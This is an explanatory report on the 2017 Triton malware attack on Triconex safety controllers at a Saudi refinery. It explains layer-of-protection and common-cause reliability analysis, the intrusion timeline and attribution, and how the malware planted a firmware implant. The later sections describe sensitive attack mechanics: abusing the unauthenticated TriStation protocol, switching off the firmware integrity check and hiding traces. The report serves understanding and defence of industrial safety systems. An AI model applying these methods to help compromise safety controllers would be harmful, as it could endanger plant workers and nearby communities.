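# The Triton attack on a Triconex safety system as a deliberate common-cause failure

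## How a plant's safety layers work and how their reliability is calculated

Triton is malware that intruders installed in 2017 on safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The security company Dragos calls it TRISIS and the US government calls it HatMan. The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, were designed to shut the plant down if the process ran outside safe limits. An early technical analysis on the security blog samvartaka described Triton as the first publicly known malware to target industrial safety controllers.

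The incident matters to safety engineers as much as to computer security specialists, because engineers justify a plant's safety with a calculation. They estimate how often something will go wrong and how likely each safeguard is to fail, then multiply the figures. The result is sound if the safeguards fail by chance and independently. An intruder who deliberately disables several of them violates both conditions.

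Plants that handle flammable or toxic substances rely on a series of safeguards. Engineers call a safeguard a protection layer if it can stop an accident independently of the others. *Introduction*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists the safeguards in order: inherently safe design, the control system and its alarms, automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical barriers such as dikes, and finally the emergency response of the plant and the surrounding community.

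### Overpressure in a vessel

Suppose a liquid boils in a closed vessel while a cooling-water circuit condenses the vapour. If the cooling water stops, vapour keeps forming and the pressure rises. If nothing stops it, the pressure will eventually rupture the vessel or a pipe, and flammable gas will escape.

The first layer to act is the distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers that runs the process in normal operation. A transmitter on the vessel measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the value the operators want and adjusts a valve that vents gas to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off excess gas. This loop of transmitter, controller and valve runs continuously and corrects ordinary fluctuations. If the pressure passes an alarm limit, the operators can also step in, for instance by starting a standby cooling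 pump.

Some disturbances are too large or too sudden for the control loop, and some begin with a fault in the control system itself. The plant has a safety instrumented system (SIS) for these cases. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), divides an SIS into sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves. In the example, a second pressure transmitter sends readings to the logic solver, a programmable controller used only for safety. The logic solver compares each reading with a "high-high" limit, set above the alarm limit. If the pressure exceeds this limit, the logic solver cuts the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which releases the air holding a shutdown valve open. A spring then closes the shutdown valve, which stops the feed to the vessel. Engineers call this kind of automatic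 shutdown a trip.

The chain from one sensor through the logic solver to one valve is a safety instrumented function. A single SIS usually performs many of these functions, all on the same logic solver. Engineers write the logic solver's program on a computer called the engineering workstation and load it from there. Some logic solvers contain redundant processors to protect against hardware faults. The Tricon, the Triconex model attacked at Petro Rabigh, has three processors.

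Designers also make the devices fail-safe, so that the most likely faults push them towards the safe position. If the shutdown valve loses its power or air supply, the spring closes it. Lundteigen points out that this raises the rate of spurious trips, in which the plant stops although nothing dangerous is happening.

If the pressure still rises, the relief valve opens. A spring presses a disc against an opening in the vessel. When the gas pushes harder than the spring, the disc lifts and gas flows out to the flare. The valve responds directly to the pressure, with no transmitter, program or network connection. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the same order on a chart of a rising process value, with "Boom" at the top and four stages below it: normal control, operator alarm, trip and mechanical action.

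### Failure on demand and the four integrity levels

A demand is an event that requires a safety layer to act. The loss of cooling is a demand on the SIS if the control loop fails to contain it. Demands on most process safety functions are rare, and the functional safety standards call a function "low-demand" if demands on it come no more than about once a year. The shutdown valve may therefore stand open for years without moving, and if it seizes, nobody will notice until the next test or demand.

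Engineers rate such equipment by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a layer does not work when a demand occurs, because a failure rate per hour is a poor guide to whether it will work when needed. The PFD depends on how often hidden faults arise and how long they stay hidden. Suppose a shutdown valve seizes once in fifty years on average and technicians test it every year. It has about a 2% chance of seizing in any one year, and because the fault can arise at any point between two tests, it stays hidden for half a year on average. The valve is therefore out of action about 1% of the time, which gives a PFD of 0.01. Testing every six months would halve the PFD.

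The standards sort safety functions by PFD into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The PFD limits for each level are a tenth of those for the level below, so a higher level means a more reliable function. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* also lists the risk reduction factor for each level, calculated as the reciprocal of the PFD.

| Level | PFD in low-demand operation | Risk reduction factor |
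|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A function with a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band, fails on average once in 200 demands. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* says the process industry goes no higher than SIL 3 for low-demand systems. Railway signalling uses SIL 4 because no further layers back up the signals.

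The PFD covers some kinds of failure much better than others. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains how the standards distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as corrosion or fatigue, and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from an existing fault in the design, the software or a procedure, and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, which may work perfectly and never detect smoke. Replacing it with another of the same type in the same spot would not help, because only a change to the installation removes the fault.

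Manufacturers can estimate random failures statistically, such as how often a type of transmitter wears out, but they can't know how each customer will install, program and maintain it. Lundteigen notes that manufacturers' failure rates leave out systematic faults for this reason. Yet many of the failures that plants find in operation have systematic causes. The standards address these partly through requirements for how engineers design the hardware, write and check the software, and document their work, which grow stricter with each SIL. A function can therefore fall short of its SIL because of careless work, even if its calculated PFD is excellent.

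Even so, Bridges, Dowell and Massello argue in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026) that the calculation is too generous, because the standards count only the instruments when setting out how to calculate a function's SIL. Bridges and Dowell helped to originate layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which is described below. The calculation leaves out human errors, such as a technician forgetting to take the function out of bypass after maintenance or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They argue that when such errors are included, a function rated SIL 3 on paper can turn out to be SIL 1 in the plant. They cite their own earlier papers for the details, so the size of the effect is open to question, but Lundteigen also says in *Functional Safety* (2026) that the PFD omits some types of failure.

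Three standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are common in this field. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. IEC 61511 governs how process plants specify, design, operate and maintain an SIS, usually one made of certified products. IEC 62443 covers the cybersecurity of industrial automation and control systems.

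### A worked layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the usual method for deciding whether a plant has enough layers and how reliable a new one must be. A team of specialists takes one initiating event and one consequence, estimates how often the event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each layer that could prevent the consequence. The team compares the result with the frequency the company or the regulator will tolerate. If the vessel's cooling fails once in ten years, the frequency of the initiating event is 0.1 per year.

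| Step | Figure | Frequency of events that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling | 0.1 a year | once in 10 years |
| Control loop fails to contain it | PFD 0.1 | once in 100 years |
| SIL 2 safety function fails | PFD 0.01 | once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve fails | PFD 0.01 | once in 1,000,000 years |

The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year, or one accident in a million years. This means a one-in-a-million chance of the accident each year, or about one such accident a year across a million identical vessels. Lundteigen reports that offshore operators often tolerate a single hazardous event, such as overpressure, no more than once in 100,000 years. The frequency in this example is a tenth of that limit. LOPA gives only an order of magnitude, so a factor of two either way has little meaning.

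The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published the figures for the control loop and the relief valve in the first LOPA textbook, for screening purposes. Both figures come with conditions. A team may credit the control loop with a failure probability no lower than 0.1, because a lower figure would imply SIL 1 reliability or better for equipment that wasn't built to the safety standards. The team may take this credit only if the initiating event is outside the control loop. If the initiating event were a fault in the loop itself, at the same frequency of 0.1 a year, the loop would get no credit and the result would be one accident in 100,000 years.

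A maintenance mistake can also disable the relief valve. Crews often need a block valve beside it so that they can isolate it for repair, and they sometimes forget to reopen the block valve. The committee writing a later industry guideline compared studies from several companies. Bridges and colleagues report that the relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, but the chance of finding a block valve wrongly closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even when it was tagged to stay open. The committee concluded that a site should assign a PFD of 0.1 to a relief valve with ordinary block valves until it has either proved through independent audits that its crews do better or installed something more dependable than tags. In the example, that would again raise the accident frequency tenfold.

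The SIL 2 function is on the boundary with SIL 1. When the required PFD is exactly 0.01, Lundteigen advises the cautious choice of building the function to SIL 2.

### Independence and common-cause failure

What permits the multiplication is independence. Dowell, in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, puts the rule in two parts: a layer must be independent of the initiating cause and of the other layers. In terms of probability, the relief valve must be no more likely to fail on the occasions when the SIS has failed than on any other occasion. The full expression for the accident frequency is

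initiating frequency × P(control loop fails) × P(SIS fails, given that the control loop has failed) × P(relief valve fails, given that both have failed).

Each of these probabilities is also conditional on cooling having been lost. LOPA replaces them with the ordinary PFDs, which is correct only if the earlier failures do not affect the probability of the later ones. According to Bridges and colleagues, if the layers are not independent, the team cannot use LOPA and has to use more detailed methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures, including failures of shared components, lead to an accident.

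In practice, independence means separate equipment and separate people. The SIS needs its own transmitter, logic solver and valve. A team must not count the same operating shift twice in one scenario, for example once for answering an alarm and again for closing a valve by hand. Bridges and colleagues also describe companies that count one function, with two sensors, one logic solver and two valves, as two separate functions in the analysis. If each is given a PFD of 0.01, the calculated combined PFD is 0.0001, but a fault in the shared logic solver defeats both.

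A common-cause failure is the failure of several components or layers from one shared cause. For example, two shutdown valves might both fail to close because someone fitted them with the same type of undersized actuator. The definition in IEC 61511, which Lundteigen quotes, adds that the failures must not be consequences of each other, which excludes a case where one valve bursts and wrecks the one next to it. A shared power supply can also be a shared cause, but in a fail-safe design, losing power should close the shutdown valve and cause a spurious trip, not a dangerous failure.

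Calibration errors are harder to guard against. Suppose a technician calibrates the transmitters of both the control loop and the SIS against the same faulty gauge, and both then read too low. The vessel's pressure can pass its high-high limit while both readings look normal. The control loop does not vent enough gas, the SIS does not trip, and no diagnostic alarm goes off because no part is broken.

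Such errors can have a large effect on the calculation even if they are rare. Suppose the PFDs in the example stay at 0.1 for the control loop and 0.01 for the SIS, but a tenth of the SIS's failures come from a calibration error that also disables the control loop. The two layers would then fail together on nearly two demands in 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 if they were independent, and the accident frequency would almost double. If all of the SIS's failures came from that error, the layers would fail together on one demand in 100, and the control loop would add no protection even though its own PFD had not changed. Čepin's *Common Cause Failures* gives the general rule that when safeguards that back each other up depend on one another, the chance of losing them all exceeds the product of their separate failure probabilities.

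Reliability engineers account for shared causes with the beta factor, the assumed share of a component's failures that disable all its redundant copies together. In a safety function with two identical pressure transmitters, either of which can start a trip, a beta factor of 5% means that five of every hundred dangerous failures of one transmitter also disable the other. The second transmitter gives good protection only against the other ninety-five. Engineers usually estimate beta by scoring a checklist on how the plant has designed, separated and maintained the equipment. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, a blog post from a company that certifies safety products, quotes ranges from IEC 61508 of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as sensors and valves.

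Engineers mostly use the beta factor within a single safety function, for duplicate sensors or valves. The simple LOPA multiplication has no equivalent for causes that several layers share, so the team has to establish beforehand that there are no important shared causes.

Plants accept some sharing within one SIS, where every function runs on the same logic solver. Lundteigen says this is generally acceptable because each function responds to a different scenario and the scenarios are unlikely to coincide, but she rejects putting everything on one system. A plant that ran its process shutdown, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas protection on a single logic solver could lose all of them to one fault, so regulators and standards require separate safety systems to be sufficiently independent.

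## The intrusion at Petro Rabigh in 2017

Petro Rabigh is a joint venture between Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan. Its complex on the Red Sea coast covers about 3,000 acres and produces fuels and more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year. In 2017 intruders moved through its computer networks to the safety controllers and loaded Triton onto them twice, in June and August. The plant shut down both times, but no one found the intruders until after the August shutdown.

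Sobczak's *The Inside Story of the World's Most Dangerous Malware* (E&E News, March 2019) gives the fullest account of the intrusion, drawing on non-public documents and anonymous interviews. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) gives more exact dates and figures. The laboratory compiled it from public reports for the US Department of Energy, so its agreement with earlier accounts is not independent confirmation.

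### From the office network to the safety controllers

The intruders were in Petro Rabigh's office network by May 2017. Idaho National Laboratory and E&E News say they got in through a poorly configured firewall. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, US prosecutors also date the entry to May but do not explain how it happened. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, said the attackers had been inside since 2014. The article gives no evidence for that date, which conflicts with the prosecutors' account.

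Companies usually put a buffer zone between the office network and the network that runs the plant, with firewalls to restrict what can pass. Petro Rabigh had one. Julian Gutmanis, who led Saudi Aramco's investigation according to E&E's sources, said at a conference in Miami in January 2019 that "the plant on paper had a secure architecture." But he said the buffer zone's firewall was configured insecurely, and the intruders had also broken into the private network connection that gave access from outside.

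The first traces that investigators could date are from about 23 May. The intruders gathered log files about the Triconex controllers and tried to disable the company's security systems. They then moved into the plant network through the historian, a server that stored past process readings and was connected to both networks. Around 29 May, they used stolen administrator credentials to move from the historian to an engineering workstation and installed a back door, a program that would let them return.

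According to Dark Reading's summary, prosecutors say this workstation was in the DCS and connected to the Triconex controllers. Idaho National Laboratory calls it part of the control system in one passage and a safety system workstation in another. On either description, although the control and safety systems had separate controllers, an intruder who had broken into the control network could reach a computer that communicated with the safety controllers.

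The intruders used the workstation to study how it exchanged data with the controllers. They learned that some controllers would accept new code only after someone turned a physical key to the "program" position. Staff had left the keys on other controllers in that position.

### The June trip and the missed warning

On 2 June the intruders loaded an early version of Triton onto one of these controllers. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and tripped, and the refinery stopped.

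Accounts differ on the date of the outage. Idaho National Laboratory gives 2 June. *Zeroing in on XENOTIME* (Slowik, 2022), a conference paper about who carried out the attack, reports that the indictment gives the same date. 2 June was a Friday, but Gutmanis put the outage on a Saturday evening, when most engineers are away. E&E News reports that Petro Rabigh called in specialists from Schneider Electric on a Saturday during Ramadan, which would fit an outage the day before, on 2 June. The indictment's date is probably more reliable, because prosecutors tie it to a specific attempt to install the malware.

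Accounts differ more sharply on who misread the trip. Gutmanis blamed Schneider Electric. He said Schneider's staff pulled logs and diagnostics from the controller, checked its mechanics, studied the data in their laboratory and concluded that the failure was mechanical. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the customer had removed the main processors and sent them to its laboratory in Lake Forest, California, where engineers found no fault and sent them back.

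E&E News supports Gutmanis's account on one point, that Schneider specialists ran tests at the plant. But Gutmanis joined the investigation only after the August trip, and Schneider had a reputation to defend. Idaho National Laboratory's account doesn't settle who made the diagnosis either, because it credits the refinery's engineers in its summary and Schneider's engineers later.

Whoever examined the controller was looking for a broken part. Triton was in the controller's memory, which Schneider said cleared when the processors lost power, so removing them for inspection destroyed the evidence. Schneider's engineers could then test only whether the controllers performed their safety function, and the controllers passed. This kind of test can reveal a hardware failure, but it cannot show that someone had altered the software before the power went off.

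A working controller had shut down a refinery that seemed to be running normally, and nobody had explained why. The engineers may have taken it for a spurious trip. The remaining evidence was outside the controller, on the engineering workstation, which contained the back door and had Windows event logs showing remote sessions. "They should have investigated what occurred in the plant," Gutmanis said. Dark Reading notes that safety controllers usually belong to engineering teams rather than security teams, which may help explain why no one checked.

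Gutmanis also criticised Schneider's later advice to move the safety system to a more secure network design. He thought this sensible for a new plant but risky during an incident, because the move could expose administrator credentials to a system that the intruders still controlled.

The refinery restarted after seven days, and the intruders had another nine weeks to work. Gutmanis said they ran their programs several times in June and July. Prosecutors allege that the intruders also put credential-stealing software on the historian and returned with a version of Triton customised for the plant's model of controller. The intruders had infected one controller in June and at least six by August.

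Staff missed other warnings. Petro Rabigh's antivirus software flagged a tool for stealing passwords. Operators saw alarms from the safety controllers while the intruders were loading code, but dismissed them because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. Idaho National Laboratory counted 14 signs that staff had a good chance of noticing in the 90 days before the August trip. It estimated that the company could have understood the attack in less than ten days if it had noticed these signs earlier. The laboratory made this estimate in hindsight, knowing which signs mattered.

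### The trip of 4 August

At 7:43 pm on Friday 4 August the safety system tripped again. The control room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Prosecutors allege that the intruders had installed the new version of Triton on one controller and that it had copied itself to others within hours. Dark Reading's 2019 article dates the trip to 7 August, but E&E News, Idaho National Laboratory and the indictment give 4 August.

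Early reports by Schneider and the investigators mentioned a single safety controller. Gutmanis raised the number to six, but Dark Reading's article about his talk is unclear about what he was counting. It first says that the attackers infected "six engineering systems", not two as investigators had reported, and later refers to six infected Triconex shutdown systems. Both phrases probably refer to the same six controllers, because the article describes the safety controllers as equipment that engineering teams look after. Idaho National Laboratory also counts six controllers, and E&E News at least six. E&E News describes two shutdown systems tripping, while the laboratory says all six did.

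The laboratory is also the only source to say that the intruders "triggered" the malware and so caused the August shutdown, although it calls the June trip an accident. The investigators and the US government describe both trips as failures of the attack. Gutmanis thought the intruders probably had not meant to shut anything down, and E&E's sources said the intruders had wanted to keep their access and wait. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* attributes both shutdowns to a fault that Triton caused when the intruders deployed it. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) blames bugs in the malware.

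The intruders' methods also suggest that the trips were accidental. Slowik points out that anyone who only wanted to stop the plant could have used simpler means. Triton was designed to change the safety controllers unnoticed, but the trips led investigators to it.

Slowik thinks the intruders most likely planned to disable the safety system and then use their access to the control system to drive the process into a dangerous state. In the example of the pressurised vessel, they would have manipulated the control loop and disabled the automatic shutdown, leaving only the relief valve to prevent a rupture. No one has published evidence that they had prepared the second step, so this remains an inference from their access and the tool they built or obtained.

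The infected controllers protected hazardous equipment. They handled burner management, which keeps furnaces from filling with unburnt fuel, and sulphur recovery, which processes toxic hydrogen sulphide. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of hydrogen sulphide, and also warned of explosions from high pressure and temperature.

### Outages and losses

Neither trip caused physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory reports outages of seven days in June and ten in August, and puts the lost revenue from the August outage at about $938,000. Gutmanis said each affected plant in the complex was down for at least a week, which is broadly consistent with those durations.

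The revenue figure of $938,000 is harder to accept. E&E News puts Petro Rabigh's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day. At that rate, $938,000 is less than an hour's sales, and ten days without production would have cost roughly $250 million. The laboratory describes a complete shutdown of the facility, while E&E News says only part of the complex went offline. A partial shutdown would explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The $938,000 may therefore measure something narrower than lost sales. It also leaves out the June outage, the investigation and the work of cleaning the networks, so it is unreliable as the total cost of the attack.

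### Investigation and disclosure

After the August trip, Petro Rabigh's engineers searched more widely and found suspicious traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. The company called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of it. Gutmanis recalled a "state of panic" in which the investigators could not at first rule out a malicious employee. They soon found Triton's files and other malware, and concluded that they had to treat the entire organisation as compromised.

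The intruders noticed the investigation by mid-August and deleted traces of Triton from the engineering workstations. When the company changed its passwords and began requiring a code sent by phone, the intruders changed the phone numbers on some accounts so that they would receive the codes. The Aramco team could not remove the intruders and urged Petro Rabigh to bring in outside help. Petro Rabigh then hired the US security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant took over the response.

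A regional news outlet reported on 14 August that Petro Rabigh had resolved a "brief outage". According to the FBI, the intruders later got into a file server to find out how the plant had responded to the attack.

FireEye made the case public on 14 December 2017, describing the victim only as a critical infrastructure organisation. It judged that the activity fitted a state preparing for an attack. Dragos published its own analysis at about the same time. Idaho National Laboratory dates that analysis to November, but Slowik's reference list gives 13 December. E&E News named Petro Rabigh in its 2019 account. US prosecutors later did not name the refinery, though Hart Energy reported that the British government had said it was in Saudi Arabia.

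### Who was responsible

Iran was the first suspect, as it had reason to attack Saudi industry. FireEye found signs that a group with suspected links to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks, but other clues pointed to Russia.

In October 2018 FireEye publicly linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow. Someone using an internet address registered to the institute had been reading public reports about Triton. A username inside one of the group's tools matched one on a Russian social media site. Slowik adds that tools from the intrusion had turned up in a malware-testing environment that FireEye connected to a person at the institute.

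FireEye said it had "high confidence" in the link, but it had no specific evidence that the institute had or had not built Triton itself. It inferred from the expertise there that the institute could have done so. It also could not rule out that employees had acted without their employer's knowledge, though it thought this less plausible. Slowik considers the evidence published at that stage largely circumstantial.

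The US government officially backed the attribution on 23 October 2020, when the Treasury sanctioned the institute. Orrick's *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020) explains that the legal basis was the Treasury's determination that the institute had knowingly undermined cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. This determination was an executive finding, not a court verdict. The sanctions block any property the institute has under US jurisdiction and generally bar US persons from dealing with it.

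Chemistry World reported that the Treasury held the institute responsible for building customised tools that enabled the attack. Slowik notes that this wording does not cover building Triton or using it at the plant. Some summaries omit this distinction, including one by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which wrote that the institute had designed Triton.

In June 2021, a federal grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, on charges of conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two charges carry up to 20 years in prison each and the third up to five. The Justice Department unsealed the charges on 24 March 2022. Prosecutors allege that between May and September 2017 Gladkikh and others broke into the refinery's systems, moved from the office network to the workstation, and tried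 to install Triton on 2 June and 4 August. The department notes that an indictment is only an allegation and that defendants are presumed innocent.

The department's announcement says that "the conspirators" designed Triton. Slowik found that the indictment does not attribute the development or testing of the malware to Gladkikh. He doubts that one person could have carried out the intrusion and written Triton at the same time. Because the indictment refers to other conspirators, known and unknown, the developers could have been colleagues at the institute or people from another organisation. Slowik also thinks a research institute is unlikely to have mounted such an operation on its own initiative, but no public evidence identifies who ordered it.

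The motive is equally uncertain. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017, and King Salman visited Moscow that October. Some observers told E&E News that the refinery might have been a convenient place to practise, and Gutmanis also raised the idea of a testing ground. Slowik considers whether Russia wanted a way to threaten Saudi industry if relations soured, but says no evidence confirms this.

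### The group's activity after 2017

Prosecutors allege that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched refineries belonging to a US company and tried without success to break into its computers. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy, adds that other people associated with TsNIIKhM had tried to reach the plant systems of a US-based company. The agencies had no information that any of them had intentionally disrupted US energy infrastructure.

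Security companies have reported further activity by the group, which Dragos calls XENOTIME. In 2019 Mandiant disclosed an intrusion at another, unnamed facility. That year Dragos reported that the group had been researching US electric utilities since at least late 2018, and in 2022 it described attempts to survey liquefied natural gas operations, probably also in the United States. None of these reports describes another attack on a safety system that disrupted a plant.

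The public evidence for them is also weaker than for the events of 2017. Slowik observes that mostly private companies have linked the later activity to the people who attacked Petro Rabigh. He suggests that XENOTIME may be a label for several organisations with a common sponsor rather than a single team.

On the day the Justice Department unsealed the indictment, the FBI warned that TsNIIKhM was still targeting the energy industry worldwide. The FBI noted that Schneider had fixed the vulnerability in a new version of the Tricon in June 2018 but that some plants still used older versions. An undated Dragos profile also describes the group as active. Dragos considers Triton hard to reuse at scale because its developers tailored it closely to one plant, but warns that other attackers could copy the approach. The FBI says that someone could design a similar attack against other makes of safety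 system.

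## What the malware did inside the safety controller

Triton's developers wrote it for the Tricon, a controller that can keep protecting a plant after some of its own parts fail. Schneider Electric advertises that TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has approved the Tricon for safety functions up to SIL 3. Schneider also claims more than a billion hours of operation with no failure on demand. That figure would be more meaningful with a count of the demands, and it is little evidence of what happens when an intruder changes the program.

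### Three processors running one program

The Tricon protects against broken parts with triple modular redundancy, in which three processors run the same program and the majority value is used. Invensys, which made the Tricon before Schneider Electric did, explained the design in *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010), a document for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The document covers the nuclear version of the Tricon generation that Triton could infect.

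Each processor has its own module and its own channel for reading sensors and operating valves. The three modules share no clocks, power regulation or circuitry, as samvartaka points out, so an electrical fault in one should not spread to the others. In every cycle, each processor reads the sensors and sends its readings to the other two over a dedicated link. If the readings differ, the processors use the value that two of them have, and the third corrects its copy. All three then run the program on the agreed readings and compare the results.

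Suppose the high-high limit for the pressurised vessel is 12 bar and the pressure has reached 13, but a fault in one channel produces a reading of 9. Two processors have 13, so the third replaces its 9 with 13. Because 13 is above the limit, all three trip the plant.

The processors also keep a history of such corrections, which lets them distinguish a momentary difference in timing from a persistent fault. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the controller takes a processor out of service if its outputs differ from those of the other two. The Tricon can continue on two processors and, if necessary, on one. If a technician pulls out a working processor by mistake, the controller raises an alarm but the plant keeps running.

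If all the channels work but someone has changed the limit in the program to 30 bar, each processor reads 13 bar, compares it with 30 and does not trip. Voting does not catch the change because the processors all agree, and voting compares them with one another, not with the limit the engineers intended. A mistake by the plant's own programmer would go undetected in the same way. It would be a systematic failure, which adding more processors would not prevent.

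Engineers load programs through a communication module that connects the controller to the network. According to a footnote in the Invensys document, this module is not triplicated and sends every incoming message separately to each of the three processors, so one download reaches all three. Invensys does not state this explicitly, but the design depends on it, because the processors can compare results only if they run the same program. The intruders therefore did not have to break into each processor separately.

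Invensys also used "security" in a narrow sense. It followed NRC guidance that used the word to mean protection against predictable, nonmalicious acts, such as an operator's slip or the misbehaviour of connected equipment. The NRC dealt with deliberate attacks in separate rules, so Invensys assessed the Tricon's safeguards in this document against faults and mistakes, not against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

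### From an ordinary program to the firmware

A Tricon runs two kinds of software. The plant's engineers write the control program, which contains the limits and the actions to take when the process crosses them. The manufacturer supplies the firmware, the software that runs the control program and handles network messages.

The engineers' programming software could not modify the controller's firmware, according to wording that Invensys proposed and the NRC staff accepted in the NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. Changing the firmware required a separate tool, and someone had to take the controller out of service and remove the module from its rack. Triton changed the firmware over the network, in the controller's working memory, while the controller was running.

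CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which the agency prepared with Schneider Electric and others, is the most detailed public account of how the malware worked inside the safety controller. The table lists the parts of the attack by function.

| Part | Where it ran | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | A computer on the safety network | Contacted the controller, loaded the other parts and checked that they had worked |
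| Test program | The controller | Set a value that the loader could read back, as a sign that the attack could proceed |
| Injector | The controller | Gained higher privileges and placed the implant in the firmware |
| Implant | The controller's firmware | Read memory, wrote to memory and ran code on command |
| Final payload | Unknown | Unknown, because investigators never recovered it |

The intruders disguised the loader as Triconex software for reviewing logs. The loader used TriStation, the protocol that the engineers' software uses to load programs and check the controller's state. TriStation had no authentication, so the controller did not verify who sent a command. Plants could restrict access by network address, but an intruder on the engineering workstation already had an approved address.

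The manufacturer had not published the protocol, so Triton's developers had to work it out. CISA thinks they could have done this by studying a similar, documented Triconex protocol, other manufacturers' manuals and the traffic between a workstation and a controller. samvartaka suggests they may also have reverse-engineered the workstation software and the firmware. Knowing the protocol let them do much of what an engineer could do, including reading programs from the controller, loading new ones, and starting and stopping them.

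The loader added the injector to the controller's list of programs as though an engineer were making a small change. A Tricon accepts such changes while it is running, so the plant did not have to stop. The controller then ran the injector once per cycle, usually about once a second, along with the plant's own program. The injector exploited a flaw in the firmware to gain privileges that a control program should never have, copied the implant into the firmware's memory, and then dropped the privileges.

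The Tricon should have caught this, because it compared the firmware in working memory with the permanent copy and stopped with a fault if they differed. This check could detect a change shared by all three processors because the permanent copy was a fixed reference. But it ran on the processors that the intruders were taking over, and the injector switched it off. CISA found that the controller would otherwise have faulted.

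Finally, the loader overwrote the injector with a program that did nothing. Engineers can delete a program from a Tricon only through a full download, which requires stopping the control program. CISA thinks this is probably why the developers overwrote the injector instead of deleting it. samvartaka describes the dummy program as a likely attempt to hide evidence, and both explanations may be right.

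The implant was still in the firmware, ready to receive commands. An intruder could use it to read the plant's safety program, change a trip limit or run further code. CISA confirmed this by running its own code through the implant, but it first fixed known bugs in the implant, so the test does not show that the intruders' copy would have worked reliably.

The implant existed only in working memory, so a full reset removed it. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the US government's first report on the malware, notes that the permanent copy of the firmware could not be altered. This is why the inspection after the June trip found no trace of the malware.

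Prosecutors allege that Triton copied itself from one controller to others in the August attack, which is hard to reconcile with the published samples. Dragos found that the loader attacked one controller each time it ran, so attacking several would have required another script to call it repeatedly. The code included a function for finding controllers on the network, but samvartaka reports that the intruders did not use it and specified their targets directly. They may have used such a script, or the August version may have differed from the published samples.

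### Why turning the key would not have removed the implant

The Tricon has a key switch with four positions. RUN, the normal setting, lets outside computers read from the controller but not write to it. REMOTE also lets them change selected values in the control program. PROGRAM lets engineers load programs, and STOP halts the control program. Invensys expected plants to leave the switch at RUN, remove the key and store it securely.

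At Petro Rabigh, staff had left the key switch at PROGRAM on the controllers that the intruders infected. Triton's loader checked the position and stopped if the switch was set to anything else. Dragos therefore considered an attack much less likely on a controller set to RUN. ICS-CERT acknowledged that many plants have to reprogram their safety controllers fairly often and cannot leave the key at RUN all the time. Such plants can still give an intruder much less time by turning the key to PROGRAM only while they reprogram.

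Once the implant was in place, the key no longer controlled what the intruders could do. The key switch has three sets of contacts, one for each processor. The processors read the switch's position and vote on it, and the controller uses the result to decide which commands to accept. This arrangement copes well with a broken contact, but it relies on the firmware to enforce the setting. Turning the key does not disconnect anything, although the NRC staff accepted Invensys's description of the switch as "a physical interlock", which may suggest that it does.

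The implant was inside the firmware and ran the intruders' commands regardless of the key's position. If an engineer had turned the key to RUN after the infection, the controller would have rejected new programs, including those from Triton's loader, but the intruders could still have used the implant to alter the controller from any computer on the safety network. According to samvartaka, the implant would also have survived if engineers had reset the control program from their workstation.

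### Conflicting reports about an unknown vulnerability

CISA describes a previously unknown vulnerability in versions 10.0 to 10.4 of the Tricon's firmware, which the injector used to gain its privileges. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, follow CISA in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Dragos, however, wrote in December 2017 that Triton exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, and samvartaka wrote a month later that it used no "0-days", flaws still unknown to the manufacturer.

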